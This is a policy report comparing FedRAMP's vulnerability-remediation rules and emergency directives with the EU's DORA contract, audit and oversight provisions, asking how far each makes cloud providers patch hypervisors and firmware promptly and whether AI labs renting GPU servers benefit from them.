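| Duty | Wording |
|---|---|
| Find vulnerabilities systematically and promptly | MUST |
| Track, evaluate, mitigate, remediate and report them promptly | MUST |
| Treat failures in this process as vulnerabilities too | MUST |
| Lower a vulnerability's impact rating within the fixed periods | SHOULD |
| Remediate KEV vulnerabilities by CISA's due dates | SHOULD |
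| Check for vulnerabilities at the set intervals | SHOULD |

FedRAMP requires providers to have a working process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but it only recommends specific deadlines, so taking ten days to fix a vulnerability with a two-day deadline does not in itself break a binding rule. Persistent lateness could still amount to a breach, because a provider must act "promptly" and must treat a failing process as a vulnerability. FedRAMP would have to judge that from the provider's overall conduct rather than a single missed deadline.

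In its June notice, FedRAMP said the KEV rule required remediation by CISA's dates "unless there are valid technical reasons not to do so". The final rule, published eight days later, uses SHOULD, which does not limit the reasons to technical ones, so a provider might argue that restarting its hosts would disrupt too many customers. The final rule presumably takes precedence, but judging by the notice, FedRAMP would probably be hard to persuade with a purely commercial reason.

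FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) will require providers to explain, in a new record, how they follow each rule that applies to them or why they do not. A provider that does not follow a rule must also describe the resulting risk to customers, and a senior official must accept its reason. FedRAMP does not specify whose official this is, but it is probably the provider's, since the provider keeps the record. The record must also include independent checks.

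An agency official could usually refuse a deviation under the older rule, but under a SHOULD rule the provider decides whether to deviate, and the agency can read the explanation afterwards.

Existing Rev5 providers don't have to keep the new record until 1 August 2027. They then have a grace period until their first independent assessment after that date. Because assessments are annual, some may not need a complete record until well into 2028. In the meantime, they would have to use their existing security documents to explain any departures from the patching rules.

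The record covers a provider's general approach to each rule, while a flaw that misses its deadline appears in the provider's vulnerability reports. The provider also has a good deal of freedom here, because FedRAMP counts a vulnerability as accepted if the provider "does not intend to fully mitigate or remediate" it. A provider can therefore accept a flaw early instead of waiting for the 192-day cut-off.

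FedRAMP defends this flexibility because it wants providers to find their own ways of following the rules and to compete on how well they do it. It calls taking the maximum time "the absolute worst case lazy approach". But critics fear that providers will race to automate and report without making their services much safer, according to *FedRAMP NTC-0014*, a post by Coalfire, a security firm that sells FedRAMP services.

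Competition could push providers to patch faster if agencies could compare how long each one took to remove serious flaws. But a provider can meet most of the VDR deadlines without removing any flaws, so meeting those deadlines doesn't show how quickly it removes them.

### What agencies can do for themselves

When CISA issues a directive that affects cloud services, FedRAMP tells certified providers what to do, collects their answers and passes them to agencies. Under FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*, agencies should not contact providers individually, because this duplicates work and can slow the response.

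In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP also told agencies not to request vulnerability information beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency's head, or someone acting for the head, finds a demonstrable need. Under existing White House budget office policy, an agency that makes such a request must then notify FedRAMP.

Without this arrangement, a provider with dozens of agency customers could spend the first two days of an emergency answering the same question dozens of times. The provider also has more reason to listen to FedRAMP, which controls access to the whole federal market, than to one small agency. The drawback is that an agency with an unusual concern, such as the firmware on the servers it uses, has to justify asking about it.

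FedRAMP stresses that certification does not mean the whole government has accepted the risk, so an agency can still refuse to use a certified service or stop using it. But moving a large system to another cloud usually takes much longer than installing a patch, so leaving is a poor way to get an urgent fix. The prospect of losing the contract may still influence a provider over several years.

### Emergency Directive 26-03

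FedRAMP deadlines are much firmer when CISA issues an emergency directive. In February 2026, CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 about flaws in Cisco's SD-WAN products, which manage the network connections between an organisation's sites. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) went out at 5:55 pm Washington time on 25 February and gave providers until 5 pm on 27 February, about 47 hours, to install Cisco's updates and report back. CISA set this deadline, which applied to every provider regardless of certification level.

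Providers had to:

- find every affected Cisco system within their certified service;
- install the updates for all the flaws named in the directive;
- tell each agency customer what they had done;
- complete a response form, even if they had no affected systems.

All of these were MUST rules. FedRAMP used SHOULD only for collecting logs, looking for signs of an attack and strengthening the systems' defences. The instructions for installing the updates also did not let providers mitigate the flaws first and patch later, which most of the VDR deadlines allow.

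FedRAMP was less specific about the penalty than about the deadline. It said corrective action "MAY" follow if a provider's response showed failings in its incident response or continuous monitoring. It also ruled out the separate penalties for ignoring FedRAMP emails, because it had already announced a different schedule for testing inboxes.

Two months later, at 2 pm on 23 April, FedRAMP (2026) sent out similar instructions under Emergency Directive 25-03, which concerned Cisco firewalls. Providers that found no sign of a break-in had to install Cisco's updates by the end of the next day. They also had to unplug each affected device from its power supply by 29 April, because restarting it would not remove the malware. No agency could have done this itself, since the devices were in the providers' data centres. This time FedRAMP said it would publicly announce when a provider was not following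 the inbox rules, as a penalty.

CISA could use the same approach for a hypervisor or firmware flaw once a patch was available, but customers would get a firm date only after CISA had decided the flaw was an emergency.

It is also hard to tell how well these orders worked. FedRAMP had published 20 notices by 1 December 2026. They include the results of an inbox test but, judging by their listings, none reports how many providers installed the Cisco updates on time.

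### What the compliance figures show

FedRAMP does have figures on whether providers answer its messages. In 2025, its emails about Emergency Directive 25-03 "systematically failed" to reach providers because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems, according to FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP then made working inboxes compulsory and began to test them every quarter, because a 47-hour deadline achieves little if nobody at the provider reads the email.

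FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026), published in April, gives the results of an early test.

| Certification level | Providers' services that responded | Responses that met the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 88% |
| Moderate | 77% | 91% |
| Low | 80% | 98% |
| All | 80% | 93% |

The overall figures imply that only about 74% of services responded on time. Services at the high level, which handle the most sensitive data, were the most likely to respond but also the most likely to respond late.

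The response rate was much higher in July, in the first test after the grace period for the inbox rules ended. FedRAMP received responses for 652 services, or 99%, and none for the other ten. That 99% includes late responses, so the comparable earlier figure is 80%, not 74%. FedRAMP had warned providers that they would lose their certification if they failed to respond, which probably helped. But it also sent up to four reminders, searched its records for other contacts and asked agencies to help reach the providers, and some of the improvement may be due to the reminders.

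FedRAMP's treatment of the ten services that did not respond shows how it uses the threat of revocation. It had said in its test notice that failure to respond would lead to revocation. When the deadline passed on 14 July, it instead gave the providers until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan, and said it would revoke their certifications the next day if they did not. It named all ten publicly. Providers that had responded late could avoid being named publicly by submitting a plan, although FedRAMP told all agencies about them. FedRAMP's list of notices up to 1 December shows none announcing what happened to the ten.

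The ten included an Accenture business-software service, a network-management product from Aruba and a maker of security robots. None was a large general-purpose cloud. FedRAMP would find it much harder to revoke a large cloud's certification, because many agencies and other certified services may depend on it. A corrective action plan and a notice to agencies are more realistic penalties for a large provider that patches late. Those penalties could still hurt a company that competes for government contracts, especially now that the Marketplace shows corrective action plans publicly.

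The inbox tests cannot show whether a provider patches on time. A company might answer every email within an hour and take two months to update its management controllers. FedRAMP also relied on self-reporting for some results. In the early test, for example, 91% of respondents said they already met FedRAMP's requirements for secure configuration guides.

The older escalation rules at least gave FedRAMP and agencies a count of overdue vulnerabilities. The new vulnerability reports could provide better evidence if someone compiled them and published each provider's time from detection to patch. FedRAMP plans to publish response times on the Marketplace, but these are response times to FedRAMP's messages, not patching times.

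### Whether AI labs benefit from deadlines they cannot enforce

An AI lab that rents from a certified provider has no role in this process. It cannot start an escalation, and FedRAMP does not collect answers on its behalf. It may still benefit when the provider patches software that both the lab and federal agencies use.

How much it benefits depends on what it shares:

| What the lab rents | Likely benefit from FedRAMP deadlines |
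|---|---|
| Virtual machines on the same hosts as agencies | A patch to the host protects the lab too |
| Virtual machines in a separate commercial environment with the same hypervisor | Probably the same patch, but on the provider's own schedule |
| Bare-metal GPU servers | No hypervisor to patch; a firmware fix helps only if the provider also applies it to the lab's machines |
| Servers from an uncertified provider | None |

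Many providers keep their commercial and federal customers in separate environments, so FedRAMP warns agencies to check that they are using the certified version of a service. A provider that uses the same hypervisor in both environments has a practical reason to patch both, since one version is simpler to maintain than two. But FedRAMP's deadlines apply only to the certified service, so the provider could patch its federal hosts first and its commercial hosts later.

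Labs can also fail to benefit from these deadlines when they share hosts with agencies. FedRAMP's impact ratings count only harm to agencies, so a provider could meet a deadline by moving the agencies' virtual machines to patched hosts and leaving other customers on the vulnerable ones, where a lab's model weights would be as exposed as before.

The lab might not hear about the problem either. FedRAMP defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, so the theft of a lab's weights would not be reportable unless federal data was also at risk.

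A lab can get some information from the Marketplace without the provider's help. FedRAMP certifies particular offerings, not whole companies, so a lab renting from AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave has to check that the certification covers the specific service and environment it uses. Since 10 November, FedRAMP has shown a description of each certified service within an offering and the date it became available. A lab can also see whether the offering is under a corrective action plan.

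The lab needs the provider's agreement to see anything more detailed. Providers must share their certification data with "all necessary parties", which FedRAMP defines as itself, the agencies that use the service, and anyone else the provider has agreed to include. A lab with enough bargaining power could ask to be included. It might then read the provider's reasons for not following a patching rule, but it would have no right under FedRAMP to reject them.

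## Contract terms that banks must obtain from cloud providers

The EU gives its banks a different kind of leverage than FedRAMP certification provides. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has governed technology risk at financial firms since January 2025, each bank must write certain rights into its contracts with cloud providers. If a provider breaks a term, the bank can act without waiting for a regulator. However, DORA sets no patching deadline and leaves banks and providers to negotiate one. The standard terms that large providers offer banks mostly cover uptime, audits and how a bank can leave.

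### Basic terms and terms for critical functions

DORA, as published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, covers 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, trading venues and crypto-asset services, but not AI labs. A firm stays fully responsible for its legal duties even when a supplier runs its systems, so a supervisor can hold a bank to account for a missing contract term. This helps the bank negotiate, because it can truthfully say that it is not allowed to sign without the term. A provider that refuses risks its business with the whole sector.

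DORA calls technology suppliers "ICT third-party service providers", where ICT stands for information and communication technology. Article 30 lists terms for every ICT contract and additional terms for services that support a "critical or important function". A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with financial law. The required terms therefore depend on how the bank uses the technology, so the same type of virtual machine may need only the first list when it hosts a staff training site but both lists when it processes payments.

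Together with Article 28, which covers termination and exit, the two lists come to this:

| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service levels | A description of the service levels | Precise targets that the bank can monitor, with corrective action when the provider misses them |
| Security | Terms protecting the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data | Security measures, tools and policies that give "an appropriate level of security" |
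| Incidents | Help with incidents, free or at a price fixed in advance | Notice of developments that might materially affect the provider's ability to meet its service levels |
| Audit and access | Cooperation with the bank's regulators | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank and its regulators; cooperation in simulated attacks |
| Subcontracting | Whether the provider may subcontract services that support critical or important functions, and on what conditions | No further term, but the bank must assess long subcontracting chains before it signs |
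| Termination | Notice periods and a right to terminate on four grounds | No further term |
| Exit | Return of the bank's data | A transition period in which the service continues |

None of these terms contains a patching deadline, and neither does the rest of Articles 28 and 30.

### Whether DORA covers firmware

DORA's contract rules apply to "ICT services", which Article 3 defines as digital and data services that a firm receives through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The definition includes "hardware as a service" and technical support through "software or firmware updates by the hardware provider". A rented bare-metal server is hardware as a service in the ordinary sense, so a bank that rents one needs DORA's terms in the contract. A virtual machine is plainly a digital service and cannot run without a hypervisor, though the definition does not mention hypervisors.

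This determines only which contracts need the terms. It does not require anyone to write a firmware update or install it by a particular date.

It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the rules reach. A bank that rents a server has a contract with the cloud provider, but usually not with the companies that supply the server's firmware. DORA deals with such chains mainly through its rules on subcontracting. A company that sells the cloud provider a chip and later releases firmware for it may look more like an ordinary supplier than a subcontractor. If so, the bank would have no contractual connection, even an indirect one, to the only company that can write the fix.

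### What each clause does about a missing patch

The clause on *service levels* is the most natural place for a patching deadline. For critical functions, it calls for "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". A promise to patch critical hypervisor flaws within seven days would fit that description, but so would a promise of 99.99% availability, and Article 30 lets the parties choose what to measure. An availability target doesn't require the provider to fix a known flaw, since an unpatched server can keep running. It may even discourage patching if the provider must restart its hosts and the restarts count as downtime.

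The security terms are broader but vaguer. A bank may only sign with providers that comply with "appropriate" security standards, and for critical functions it must first consider whether the provider uses the most up-to-date standards. A provider that never patched its hypervisors would fail these requirements, but one that took 30 days when the bank wanted seven could cite industry practice. SemiAnalysis found in its tests that neoclouds often patch on a monthly cycle or a longer one.

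The duty to help with incidents begins too late to make a provider patch a flaw before someone attacks it. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises security and harms data or services. It defines a vulnerability separately, as a weakness that someone can exploit. An unpatched hypervisor that nobody has attacked is therefore a vulnerability but not an incident, so the duty does not yet apply.

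For critical functions, the provider must also give notice of developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service "in line with agreed service levels". A crash flaw like Januscape would probably require notice because it threatens availability. A flaw that leaks data from memory without disrupting the service might not, if the service levels cover only availability.

The bank, a third party it appoints and its regulator all have unrestricted *audit* rights over a provider that supports a critical function, and other contract terms may not limit those rights. However, where an audit would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. On a shared cloud, this exception could easily apply to inspections of the hypervisor or the management network, which are the layers the bank cannot examine from its own side.

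The four grounds for *termination* are:

1. a significant breach of law or of the contract by the provider;
2. circumstances that could change how well the provider performs the service;
3. evidenced weaknesses in the provider's overall ICT risk management, especially in how it protects data;
4. an arrangement that prevents the regulator from supervising the bank effectively.

The third ground does not require a breach of contract, so a bank could use it against a provider that patched slowly but had never promised to patch fast. However, the weakness has to concern the provider's *overall* risk management, so a single late patch would be weak evidence, much weaker than a year of late patches.

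### Banks set their own patching deadlines

Article 10 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a technical standard under DORA, requires a bank to "set deadlines for the installation of software and hardware patches" and to have an escalation procedure for deadlines it cannot meet. It does not suggest a number, so a bank could choose three days or 60, though it would have to defend the choice to its supervisor. A cloud provider with 200 bank customers could therefore in principle face 200 different deadlines, whereas under FedRAMP the government sets the same periods for every provider in a class.

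The rule is easiest to apply to systems the bank patches itself. DORA defines an ICT asset as software or hardware in the systems a firm uses, whether or not it owns them, so a provider's host could fall within the bank's patching procedure. But the bank cannot install anything on that host. It also cannot fully carry out the weekly automated scans that Article 10 requires for assets supporting critical functions, because a scanner inside a virtual machine cannot check the hypervisor's patches or the firmware beneath it.

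For suppliers, Article 10 gives the bank three further jobs. It must:

- verify that providers handle vulnerabilities in the services they supply;
- verify that they report at least the critical vulnerabilities, along with "statistics and trends", in a timely manner;
- ask them to investigate relevant vulnerabilities, find the root causes and take appropriate mitigating action.

The reports could be valuable if providers had to tell their bank customers how many critical flaws were open each quarter and for how long, information that FedRAMP does not publish. But Article 10 does not define "critical" or "timely", and it does not list the time from detection to patch among the statistics.

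The third job only requires the bank to ask. If the provider refuses, the bank has still complied with Article 10, and any duty on the provider must come from the contract. The bank also asks for *mitigation*, so a provider could apply a temporary filter and patch later, much as it can under FedRAMP's VDR rules. However, the bank has a separate duty to "monitor and verify the remediation of vulnerabilities", so it should keep the matter open until the flaw is gone.

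For assets that a provider operates, Article 11 of the same standard also requires the bank to consider a clear allocation of security roles and measures to reduce the risks from the provider's infrastructure. Allocating roles clearly would help where provider and customer share the work of an update, as they do at CoreWeave.

### How a bank's deadline can become the provider's

A second technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), offers a way to connect the bank's internal deadline to the provider. It governs the policy that a bank must follow when it contracts for critical or important functions. Article 9 requires the contract to specify how the bank will monitor the provider, including the provider's compliance with the bank's relevant policies and procedures. The policy must set out what happens when the provider misses a service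 level, "including contractual penalties where appropriate". The bank must also have measures ready to address any shortcomings it finds, and must ensure that they take effect within a defined timeframe.

The two standards together give a bank a reasonable legal argument for a patching clause. The bank must have a patching deadline and must monitor whether the provider follows the bank's relevant procedures, and it is hard to argue that a patching procedure is irrelevant to the hosts that run the bank's payments. The argument has two weak points. The regulation requires the bank to *monitor* compliance, which doesn't quite amount to requiring the provider to promise it. The bank also decides when penalties are appropriate, so it can decide they are not if it wants to sign quickly.

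Suppose a bank allows seven days to fix critical flaws in any system that handles payments. A researcher publishes a virtual machine escape, and the bank's cloud provider takes 30 days to patch its hosts. The bank must ask the provider to investigate and mitigate the flaw. On the eighth day, the bank's escalation procedure begins, which may just mean that a senior person at the bank calls a counterpart at the provider. The bank's options after that depend on the contract.

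If the contract's service levels cover only availability, a provider that takes more than seven days to patch has not missed any of them. The bank can still start an audit and record the delay as evidence that might later support termination for weaknesses in the provider's risk management. If the contract requires the provider to patch within seven days, the provider is in breach from the eighth day. The bank can then claim any penalty the contract specifies, and a long enough delay could count as a significant breach, which is the first ground for termination under DORA. DORA allows a binding patching deadline but does not require one.

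### What the large providers agreed to

The providers' documents suggest that the first contract is the usual one. Google Cloud's *EU - Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, an undated guide, describes how Google's financial-services contract addresses each point of Article 30. For service levels, it refers to Google's published availability agreements, which let a bank claim service credits when Google misses its targets. For security, it refers to general commitments in a data-processing addendum. The guide does not state a patching deadline anywhere.

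Oracle (2023) published a similar checklist almost two years before DORA began to apply. Its entry on service levels refers to a "target service availability level". Its entry on security lists the policies and agreements that protect customers' content, but doesn't specify a number of days for patching. Oracle cautions that the checklist is not part of any contract. Both documents are the sellers' descriptions of their own terms, but a company trying to reassure banks would have good reason to mention a firm patching deadline if it offered one.

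Microsoft wrote a new DORA addendum to fill gaps in its existing contracts. It gives extra termination rights to a bank that objects to a material change involving an important subcontractor. An Italian version of Microsoft's *Financial Services DORA Addendum* (2024) also lets a customer end a critical or important online service if Microsoft shows evident weakness in its overall ICT risk management. This clause closely follows DORA's third ground for termination, including the word "overall".

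The three companies' terms differ in detail:

| Provider | Right to terminate | Limits on a bank's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | For a material breach, after a period to correct it; with notice, on any of DORA's grounds or on a regulator's direction | Reasonable notice; other methods by agreement if the audit affects other customers' rights |
| Oracle | For a material breach not corrected within 30 days; on 30 days' notice, for security weaknesses, breach of law or a regulator's instruction | Oracle may refuse an audit that endangers its systems or other customers, but must try to offer similar assurance |
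| Microsoft | For evident weaknesses in overall ICT risk management, under the procedures in its financial-services terms | If the audit could disrupt other customers' rights, Microsoft must try to agree on a similar form of assurance |

Ordinary contract terms, such as Oracle's 30-day correction period, can weaken a patching deadline. Even if Oracle promised a bank a patch within seven days and missing that deadline counted as a material breach, the bank could not terminate on that ground until day 37. If Oracle installed the patch on day 36, the bank would lose that right. The separate right to terminate over security weaknesses has no correction period, but it requires 30 days' notice.

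Banks that use AWS may also face delays in inspections. *AWS Terms*, which the financial technology company FIS passes on to its clients, lets a client's regulator visit an AWS site on at least 16 business days' notice, or less if the regulator directs. The visit must be to an agreed site and serve only to confirm the client's compliance with the law. FedRAMP's longest period for a likely exploitable flaw with the highest impact rating is 8 days, so an inspector who gave the ordinary notice of more than three weeks would arrive long after a patch mattered most. These terms apply to FIS's clients, and a bank that deals directly with AWS may have better ones.

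Audits described as "unrestricted" may not be fully independent. Microsoft's 2021 financial-services terms placed examinations under the company's own "coordination and supervision". A bank that buys through a reseller also needs the reseller to pass on the audit rights, which CDW (2025) does for regulators in its DORA terms for Microsoft's online services.

Providers can also change some of their promises. Google can change its online terms, including its service-level agreements, on 30 days' notice if the change does not materially reduce the overall security of the services or customers' existing rights. AWS may modify its security standards under the addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for EU customers, as long as overall security stays the same. A provider could argue that slower firmware patching leaves "overall" security intact if something else has improved.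 A bank that wins a patching deadline should therefore put it in the signed documents, which at Google change only when both sides sign.

Google explains its uniform terms by saying that a public cloud is a "one-to-many" service, which gives all customers the same security. This explanation has some merit, because a provider cannot patch a shared host for one bank and leave it unpatched for the other customers on it. The strictest patching deadline the provider accepts therefore applies to everyone on that host. This gives providers a good reason to resist such a clause, but it also means that one customer's success would protect many others, including those with no bargaining power of their own.

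### Guidance for banks outside DORA

Banks had contract rights of this kind before DORA. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for EU banking supervisors, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019 that covered audits, subcontracting, termination and exit. DORA's binding rules now cover many of the same subjects for technology services. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out similar expectations for banks and insurers in its supervisory statement SS2/21. Providers adapted their contracts to the EBA guidelines and the UK rules, and Oracle has published checklists for both, as well as for DORA.

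In the US, the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies issued joint guidance in June 2023 on banks' relationships with suppliers. It lists subjects that a bank should consider when negotiating a contract, but it does not have the force of law. A US bank therefore cannot tell a cloud provider, as an EU bank can, that the law forbids it to sign without a given clause. Under the guidance, a bank with limited negotiating power should understand the risks that remain and decide whether it can accept them.

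None of these three documents sets a number of days for patching. Australia's prudential standard CPS 234 comes closer by requiring a bank to notify its regulator within ten business days of discovering a material security weakness that it does not expect to fix in a timely manner. The deadline covers only reporting, but a bank will presumably press its provider harder to patch if the alternative is an awkward report to the regulator.

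### Joint audits and joint bargaining

Even a large bank may be a minor customer to a cloud company. In a February 2023 report on financial firms' use of the cloud, the US Treasury warned that having so few providers in the market could give those providers outsized bargaining power. That was before DORA applied, and the law has since clearly led providers to change the terms it names: Microsoft wrote its addendum, and Google Cloud's *EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* offers updated contracts that address Article 30 and the EU standard on subcontracting. Where DORA names only a subject, as with service levels, the provider still drafts the details.

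Banks can recover some bargaining power by acting together. In a pooled audit, several customers of the same provider share one inspection. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of financial firms, ran a pooled audit of Google Cloud entirely remotely in 2020 and another in 2021. The European Commission's contracting standard expressly allows pooled audits and pooled testing, in which specialists imitate real attackers. If a bank needs Google to take part in such a test, Google requires the test to be pooled and will hire an outside tester for several customers at once, because separate tests might harm the service.

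Pooled audits suit the lower layers because few banks employ people who can judge how a provider updates the firmware on its network cards. DORA requires a bank to verify that its auditors have the right skills for technically complex services, and a group of banks can hire such people and share the cost. But audits mostly cover past work, so they can reveal that a provider took 50 days to apply a hypervisor patch last spring but do little to speed up this week's patch.

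Most banks rely on certificates and the provider's own audit reports between inspections. Under the Commission's standard, a bank may not rely on these alone over time. It must make sure that they cover the systems and key controls it has identified as important, and it must have a contractual right to request changes to their scope. A bank could name hypervisor patching and management-controller firmware as key controls and ask for the next report to cover both. The bank can only request the change, but if the provider refused, the bank could not use the report for those systems, and the provider would have to deal with audits instead.

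Joint bargaining over the terms is less developed. The European Cloud User Coalition, a group of European financial firms, has published shared requirements for public clouds since 2021. A common list spares providers from answering each bank separately, but they can decline any item on it. Clauses drafted by public authorities could carry more weight, because Article 30 obliges both banks and providers to consider them when they negotiate. In an official answer on DORA, EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, pointed to standard clauses under the Data Act, a law on access to data, as a useful tool for DORA contracts. These clauses were to cover security, exit, termination, liability and one-sided changes to the contract. A model clause with a blank for the number of days to patch would at least make each provider state how many days it could accept.

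### Whether a right to leave is worth anything

DORA's strongest remedy is termination, but a bank may be unable to use it because moving a core banking system to another cloud can take years. A provider that knows this has little to fear from a customer who threatens to leave over a late patch. DORA's own provisions reflect much of this difficulty. Banks must consider, before they sign, whether a provider is "not easily substitutable", and authorities must weigh the cost, time and risk of moving away when they decide which providers are critical to the financial system.

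The exit rules are meant to make a bank's threat to leave believable. For critical or important functions, Article 28 requires a bank to identify alternatives and to be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The bank must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The Commission's standard adds that the plan must be "realistic" and "feasible", with a schedule that fits the exit terms in the contract.

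The last requirement has some practical effect. On request, Google continues its service for 12 months after a contract ends, and Oracle for up to 12 months on certain conditions. A bank that needs three years to move would therefore have to negotiate a longer transition, simplify its systems or move some of them in advance. A supervisor could discover that the bank's right to leave was unusable in practice by comparing the schedule with the actual engineering work, but not by merely checking that the bank had a plan.

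Even with a realistic exit plan, a bank's software stays on the old provider's hosts during the transition, so the bank depends on that provider's patching for up to a year after deciding to leave.

A second provider that is already running could shorten that wait. In July 2025 the ECB (2025), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a guide on outsourcing to cloud providers. According to *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the guide's recommendations for critical or important functions include several active data centres, a hybrid cloud architecture, and more than one cloud provider or a backup provider. These measures mainly protect against outages, but a bank that keeps a working copy of its payment system on another cloud could also switch to that copy within hours or days if the first provider left a dangerous hypervisor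 flaw unpatched. The bank has to pay for two environments and monitor both providers' patching, and it gains nothing if both use the same vulnerable hypervisor or the same brand of management controller.

Termination rights can also put pressure on a provider over a longer period, particularly when combined with pooled audits. A single bank's departure may not matter much to a large cloud company. But if a pooled audit finds that a provider habitually patches its hosts late, every bank in the pool has the same evidence of weak risk management, and each has a ground to terminate under its own contract. Few would leave immediately, but all of them could put new systems with other providers without migrating existing ones or needing legal help.

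## Financial regulators' direct powers over cloud providers

DORA also lets EU authorities demand documents from a large cloud company, inspect its premises and recommend how fast it should install patches, but they cannot fine it for rejecting the recommendation. UK regulators can go further and order a provider to act by a set date. US banking agencies have been able to examine banks' technology suppliers for decades, but they disclose little about how they use this power with cloud companies.

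### Which providers the EU oversees

DORA's oversight covers only the providers that the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate as critical. The ESAs are EIOPA, the EBA and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) chose the first group of critical providers. The ESAs collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then worked with national authorities to assess each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Providers could object before the ESAs made a final decision.

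The ESAs published their list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. Its 19 companies include large cloud providers, data-centre operators and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) names the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe are not on the list.

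Under DORA, each critical provider's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three ESAs covers the sector with the most assets among the provider's financial customers. Joint examination teams, with staff from the ESAs and national authorities, carry out much of the oversight.

### What the Lead Overseer can demand

The Lead Overseer has four main powers under Article 35 of DORA, which Advisera's *Article 35* reprints. It can:

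- request information and documents;
- carry out investigations and inspections;
- request reports on what the provider has done about earlier recommendations;
- issue new recommendations.

Its inspectors can see more than a bank's auditors usually can. Under Article 39, they may enter a provider's offices and operations centres and examine any system, network or device that contributes to its services for financial firms. They could therefore ask which firmware version is running on every network card that serves a bank. They normally have to give reasonable notice, unless there is an emergency or notice would make the inspection ineffective. By contrast, the AWS terms that FIS passes on normally require 16 business days' notice for a regulator's visit.

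Article 35 allows the Lead Overseer to issue recommendations on specific security requirements or processes, "in particular in relation to the roll-out of patches". It sets no deadline in days, but the wording seems broad enough to allow a recommended seven-day limit for patching critical hypervisor flaws.

The Lead Overseer can also make recommendations about a provider's contract terms if they would help prevent a single point of failure or limit the damage from one. A hypervisor shared by hundreds of banks is arguably a single point of failure. If so, the Lead Overseer could recommend that the provider add a patching deadline to its standard contract for banks. The large providers' published terms do not include such a deadline.

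### A patching recommendation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, inspectors find that a critical provider takes 45 days to patch serious flaws in the hypervisor that runs several banks' payment systems. The Lead Overseer wants them patched within seven days. The provider refuses because faster patching would mean restarting more of its customers' machines.

The later steps come from Article 42, which Springlex's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022) reprints. The dates assume that the provider uses all the time it is allowed and that the authorities act quickly.

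| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The inspectors finish their work. |
| By 1 June | The Lead Overseer issues the recommendation. DORA allows three months for this, including 30 days for the provider to show how the change would affect customers outside the financial sector. |
| By 31 July | The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal. It refuses. |
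| August | The Lead Overseer finds the explanation insufficient and publishes the provider's name and the nature of the problem. Supervisors tell the affected banks about the risk. |
| 1 September | A supervisor decides that one bank has not dealt with the risk and warns it that an order may follow. |
| 31 October | The 60-day period after the warning ends. |
| Later | As a last resort, the supervisor may order the bank to suspend its use of the service until the provider has dealt with the risk. If necessary, it may order the bank to end the contract. |

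Eight months pass between the end of the inspection and the end of the warning period. DORA then requires the supervisor to give the bank time to move its systems. This procedure is far too slow to get a single flaw patched, but it could change how a provider handles later flaws.

The final order applies to the bank, although the provider is the one that refused. The supervisor warns the bank that an order may follow "in the absence of appropriate contractual arrangements" to address the risk, so the bank can avoid the order by getting a suitable clause into its contract. A provider that turned down its overseer in July could therefore receive the same demand from dozens of banks in September, each with a regulator's letter to show it. Together, the banks would put considerably more pressure on the provider than one bank could alone.

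Publication may also have some effect. The Lead Overseer must publicly name a provider that gives no answer or an inadequate one, unless this would cause disproportionate damage or seriously threaten financial stability. The provider could invoke this exception by arguing that attackers would benefit from knowing its hypervisors stay unpatched for 45 days. The Lead Overseer could probably meet this objection by publishing fewer technical details.

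Different supervisors may respond differently to the same refusal. If this puts a large part of the financial sector at risk, the Lead Overseer may send them a non-binding, non-public opinion to encourage a common approach.

### Whether the EU can fine a provider for refusing

DORA provides for fines, called periodic penalty payments, but they do not apply when a provider rejects a recommendation. Article 35 lists the Lead Overseer's powers in points (a) to (d). The payments enforce points (a) to (c), which cover information, inspections and reports on earlier recommendations, but not point (d), which covers the recommendations themselves.

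| What the provider does | Penalty payment? |
|---|---|
| Withholds its patching records | Yes |
| Refuses to admit inspectors | Yes |
| Fails to report what it did about a recommendation | Yes |
| Reports that it did nothing about the recommendation | No |
| Explains in writing why it will not patch faster | No |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. The Lead Overseer can require a provider to report on the "remedies" it has implemented, but the duty is only to report, not to implement any. DORA also has a separate procedure for providers that refuse recommendations, which suggests that its drafters deliberately left such refusals out of the penalty rule.

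The payments can be large where they apply. After giving the provider at least 30 days to comply, the Lead Overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for at most six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, this is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total, or 0.5% of that turnover. The total might be much smaller if the calculation used only the turnover of a designated European subsidiary. DORA's rule refers to the turnover of "the critical ICT third-party service provider" and does not mention its parent company.

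The fines therefore mainly help supervisors to obtain the patching records that banks and AI labs find hard to get.

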